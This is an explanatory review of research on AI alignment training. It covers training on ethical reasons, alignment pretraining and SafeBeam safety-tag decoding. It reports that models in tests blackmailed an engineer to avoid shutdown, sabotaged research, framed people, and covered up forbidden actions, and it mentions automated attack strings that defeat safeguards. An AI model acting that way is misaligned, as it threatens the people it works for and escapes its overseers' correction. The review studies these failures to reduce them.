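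The main comparisons also don't measure any loss of general capability. Yuan and colleagues held the rest of the training fixed and tested helpfulness on safety-related prompts, but they don't report scores in subjects such as mathematics or programming. The new model's higher helpfulness suggests that people can use more of its ability when they ask borderline questions, where filters most reduce the help users get.

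### Training on reasons and principles

Examples of good behaviour can teach a model what to do in the situations they cover and little else. Anthropic met this problem with Claude 4, which sometimes took harmful actions in fictional tests. In one, the model works as an assistant with access to a company's email, learns that an engineer plans to shut it down, and finds evidence that the engineer is having an affair. Claude 4 sometimes blackmailed the engineer. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces this mainly to a gap in safety training, nearly all of which had been ordinary chat in which the model did not use tools to act by itself. The paper suggests that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, much of it from science fiction. In line with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the story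 gave the AI a name other than Claude.

The researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on cases like the test. They generated thousands of scenarios in which an AI could reach its goal by unethical means, kept the responses in which the AI refrained from using them, and trained the model to imitate those responses. They then tried other kinds of data. The table shows the share of misaligned responses, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

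| Training data | Size in tokens | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Cases like the test, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Cases like the test, with ethical reasons as well | 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the first set of cases, the model often did the right thing without discussing the temptation. For the second set, the researchers added an instruction to the prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and defer to human decisions, and removed it before training. These responses explained why the unethical option was wrong, and training on them made much more difference than the extra examples of correct actions had.

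The advice data worked as well with about a twenty-eighth of the text, although its conversations were very different from the test. In the data, a user faces a dilemma and Claude gives advice, whereas in the test the AI faces the dilemma itself and must act. The result depended on the quality of the advice. As the last step in making the data, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training.

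The two kinds of data also differed in how far their effects spread. Training on cases like the test reduced misbehaviour on the test, but not in separate automated audits that put the model in a wide range of other situations. The model trained on advice scored best overall in one such audit. Anthropic also trained a production model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on cases like the test. Its blackmail rate fell nearly to zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training removes the symptom that would have revealed a wider problem.

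Training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though none of the material was about blackmail. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. But the models did not fully take on the character the documents describe. They gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and this gap was still present in Opus 4.5.

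Here the researchers measured the behaviour before training, and it was already common. Sonnet 4 behaved acceptably in 78% of the tests, and the model with the 65% blackmail rate refrained about a third of the time. If those rates are similar across scenarios, best-of-N with a reliable judge would almost always find a good response. The experiments show that training made a common behaviour nearly universal, but not that training created it. The researchers didn't measure how often the models explained their ethical reasons before training, but a sentence or two in the prompt was enough to make them do so.

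Selection would still have been a poor substitute for this training, because it needs a judge that can identify good behaviour in each new situation. Kutasov and colleagues tried using the preference model from Claude's own training to choose which examples to keep. This worked less well than using a judge instructed to look for the specific misbehaviour, and they think the preference model was poor at judging what was appropriate in these scenarios. Best-of-N with the same preference model would have had the same problem. Training on advice, by contrast, improved behaviour in situations for which nobody had written a check.

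Researchers disagree about how reliably such training generalises. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), writing for another Anthropic team, says that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also lists recent misconduct by Claude and other systems, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. This later post suggests that teaching reasons had not solved the problem by December 2026.

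In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report a more hopeful result. AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for ways to train away ten faults, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks. Each attempt trained a model for about half an hour on a single processor. The best methods largely preserved general capability and reduced the faults on a benchmark the agents had not used, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

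The results may differ because Chen and colleagues had the agents improve scores on several benchmarks for the same fault at once, which makes it harder to succeed by learning the quirks of one test. They also chose faults that public benchmarks already describe well. Their main measure is the share of the gap between a model's starting score and a perfect score that a method closes. Calculating this share requires a score from before training, but the share alone doesn't show how common good behaviour was at that point. A method that closes half the gap might take a model from 0% to 50% or from 90% to 95%.

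Teaching Claude's principles may reduce general ability in ways that the published results do not show. Kutasov and colleagues' main results measure misbehaviour and knowledge of the constitution, but not mathematics or coding. The 3-million-token advice set is small, which makes a large loss less likely, but training on only a thousand short refusals seriously damaged a reasoning model.

### Changing what the model reads in pretraining

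If a model falls back on its pretraining in unfamiliar situations, a developer can change how it behaves in them by changing the pretraining data. *Alignment Pretraining* tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that described AIs behaving either badly or well in high-stakes situations.

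The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios, each with two possible actions, one aligned and one misaligned. Some scenarios matched situations in the synthetic documents. Others came from textbooks the researchers had kept out of the documents to test whether the effect carries over.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, matching questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
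|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added stories of bad AI behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Added stories of good AI behaviour | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and the benefit was as large on the textbook questions. The benefit remained after all the models received the same instruction and preference training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the version with good examples then chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary version.

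The ordinary model, trained without the intervention, chose the aligned action 55% to 60% of the time. Random guessing between the two options would score 50%, so this baseline can't distinguish a model that often behaves well from one that chooses at random. A two-choice test also cannot show that a behaviour is absent. Finding out whether the ordinary model would ever propose the aligned action unprompted would require a test in which models write their own responses. The experiment does show that pretraining text can change a strong tendency, including on questions the added text did not cover.

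The added documents gave no protection against the much wider misbehaviour that can result from training a model on a narrow set of unsafe examples. The evaluations also covered only stated choices by small models, not actions in a long task.

The paper reports a small average loss in capability, but the loss was uneven across tests. When the good examples ran throughout pretraining, the average over seven tests fell from 49% to 45%. Scores for following instructions did not change, while accuracy on questions about everyday physical situations fell from 66% to 55%. Each version was trained only once, so some of these differences could be chance. Adding the good examples only near the end lowered the average by two points and kept most of the benefit. A version with 500 million synthetic tokens added in the last 1% of training chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time after post-training,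 compared with 13.2% for the version trained on about ten times as many from the start. A developer can therefore apply the method to an existing pretrained model without repeating a run that took about 20,000 hours of processor time.

### SafeBeam and a distinction learned in pretraining

Pretraining can also prepare a model for a particular output-level method. *Safety Pretraining* introduced a way to do this with tags. Wherever the training text was harmful, the researchers inserted a tag meaning "potentially unsafe content" at random points, with a 5% chance at each token. The model learned to predict the tag like any other text. It could do that well only by working out whether the passage so far was harmful. If its predictions were perfect, the probability of the tag at any position would be

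$$P(\text{tag next})\approx 0.05\times P(\text{harmful}\mid\text{text so far})$$

so a passage that was 80% likely to be harmful would give the tag a probability of 4%, and one that was 2% likely would give it 0.1%. The tag's probability is in effect a harm detector that runs at every token with no extra model.

SafeBeam is a form of beam search that uses this detector during generation. In the published setting, it keeps ten partial responses, checks how likely each one is to continue with the tag, and drops the half with the highest probabilities. The weights don't change and every word comes from the base model, so SafeBeam is an output-level method that only selects among the base model's candidates. If all ten are harmful, it still keeps the five that look least harmful.

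Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tested how much the timing of safety material matters. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. Besides the tags, the safety material included harmful pages rewritten to explain the danger and dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request. They introduced this material at the start of training, after 20%, or after 60%, and trained the models only on safe text until then. They trained a fourth model only on safe text throughout.

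With ordinary sampling, the safest models were those first given the safety material after 20% or 60% of training. The model trained only on safe text was the least safe, perhaps because it had never learned what to refuse. With SafeBeam, the safest model was the one trained on tagged text from the beginning. This held right after pretraining, after instruction training, and after further training on harmless mathematics problems, which often weakens a model's refusals.

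Measurements inside the models support the explanation that early tags teach a sharper distinction. Sam and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell safe text from harmful text using only the final layer's activations, and it did best on models that had seen the tags from the start. Some attackers, however, use an automated search to find a string of characters that defeats the model's safeguards. SafeBeam resisted these attacks much better when the safety material began after 20% or 60% of training than when it was present from the start. The study doesn't explain why.

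Early safety material did not reduce general ability. Average accuracy on seven tests was 37.2% with the material included from the start and 36.1% with safe text alone, though scores this low leave little room to detect a decline. SafeBeam refused slightly more harmless requests when the tags came early, but a larger share of the answers it gave were helpful.

Sam and colleagues don't show that refusals were absent before the safety training and appeared afterward. They compare finished models and don't report how often a model refused just before the safety material began. Their main score counts harmful answers, which a small pretrained model can avoid by writing nonsense instead of refusing. However, the training almost certainly taught the model to predict the tag after harmful passages, because ordinary web text would almost never contain it, though nobody measured how often the model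 predicted it beforehand.

SafeBeam would not work on a model that had never learned the tag, because the tag would have roughly the same negligible probability after every candidate. The decoding rule adds very little information, and it selects for something a developer deliberately put into the base model. *Safety Pretraining* reports that tags taught only in fine-tuning stop working after later training on harmless data, so adding them at the end may not be enough. Most operators who rely on output-level methods get their base model from another company, and they can use SafeBeam only if that company planned for it during pretraining.
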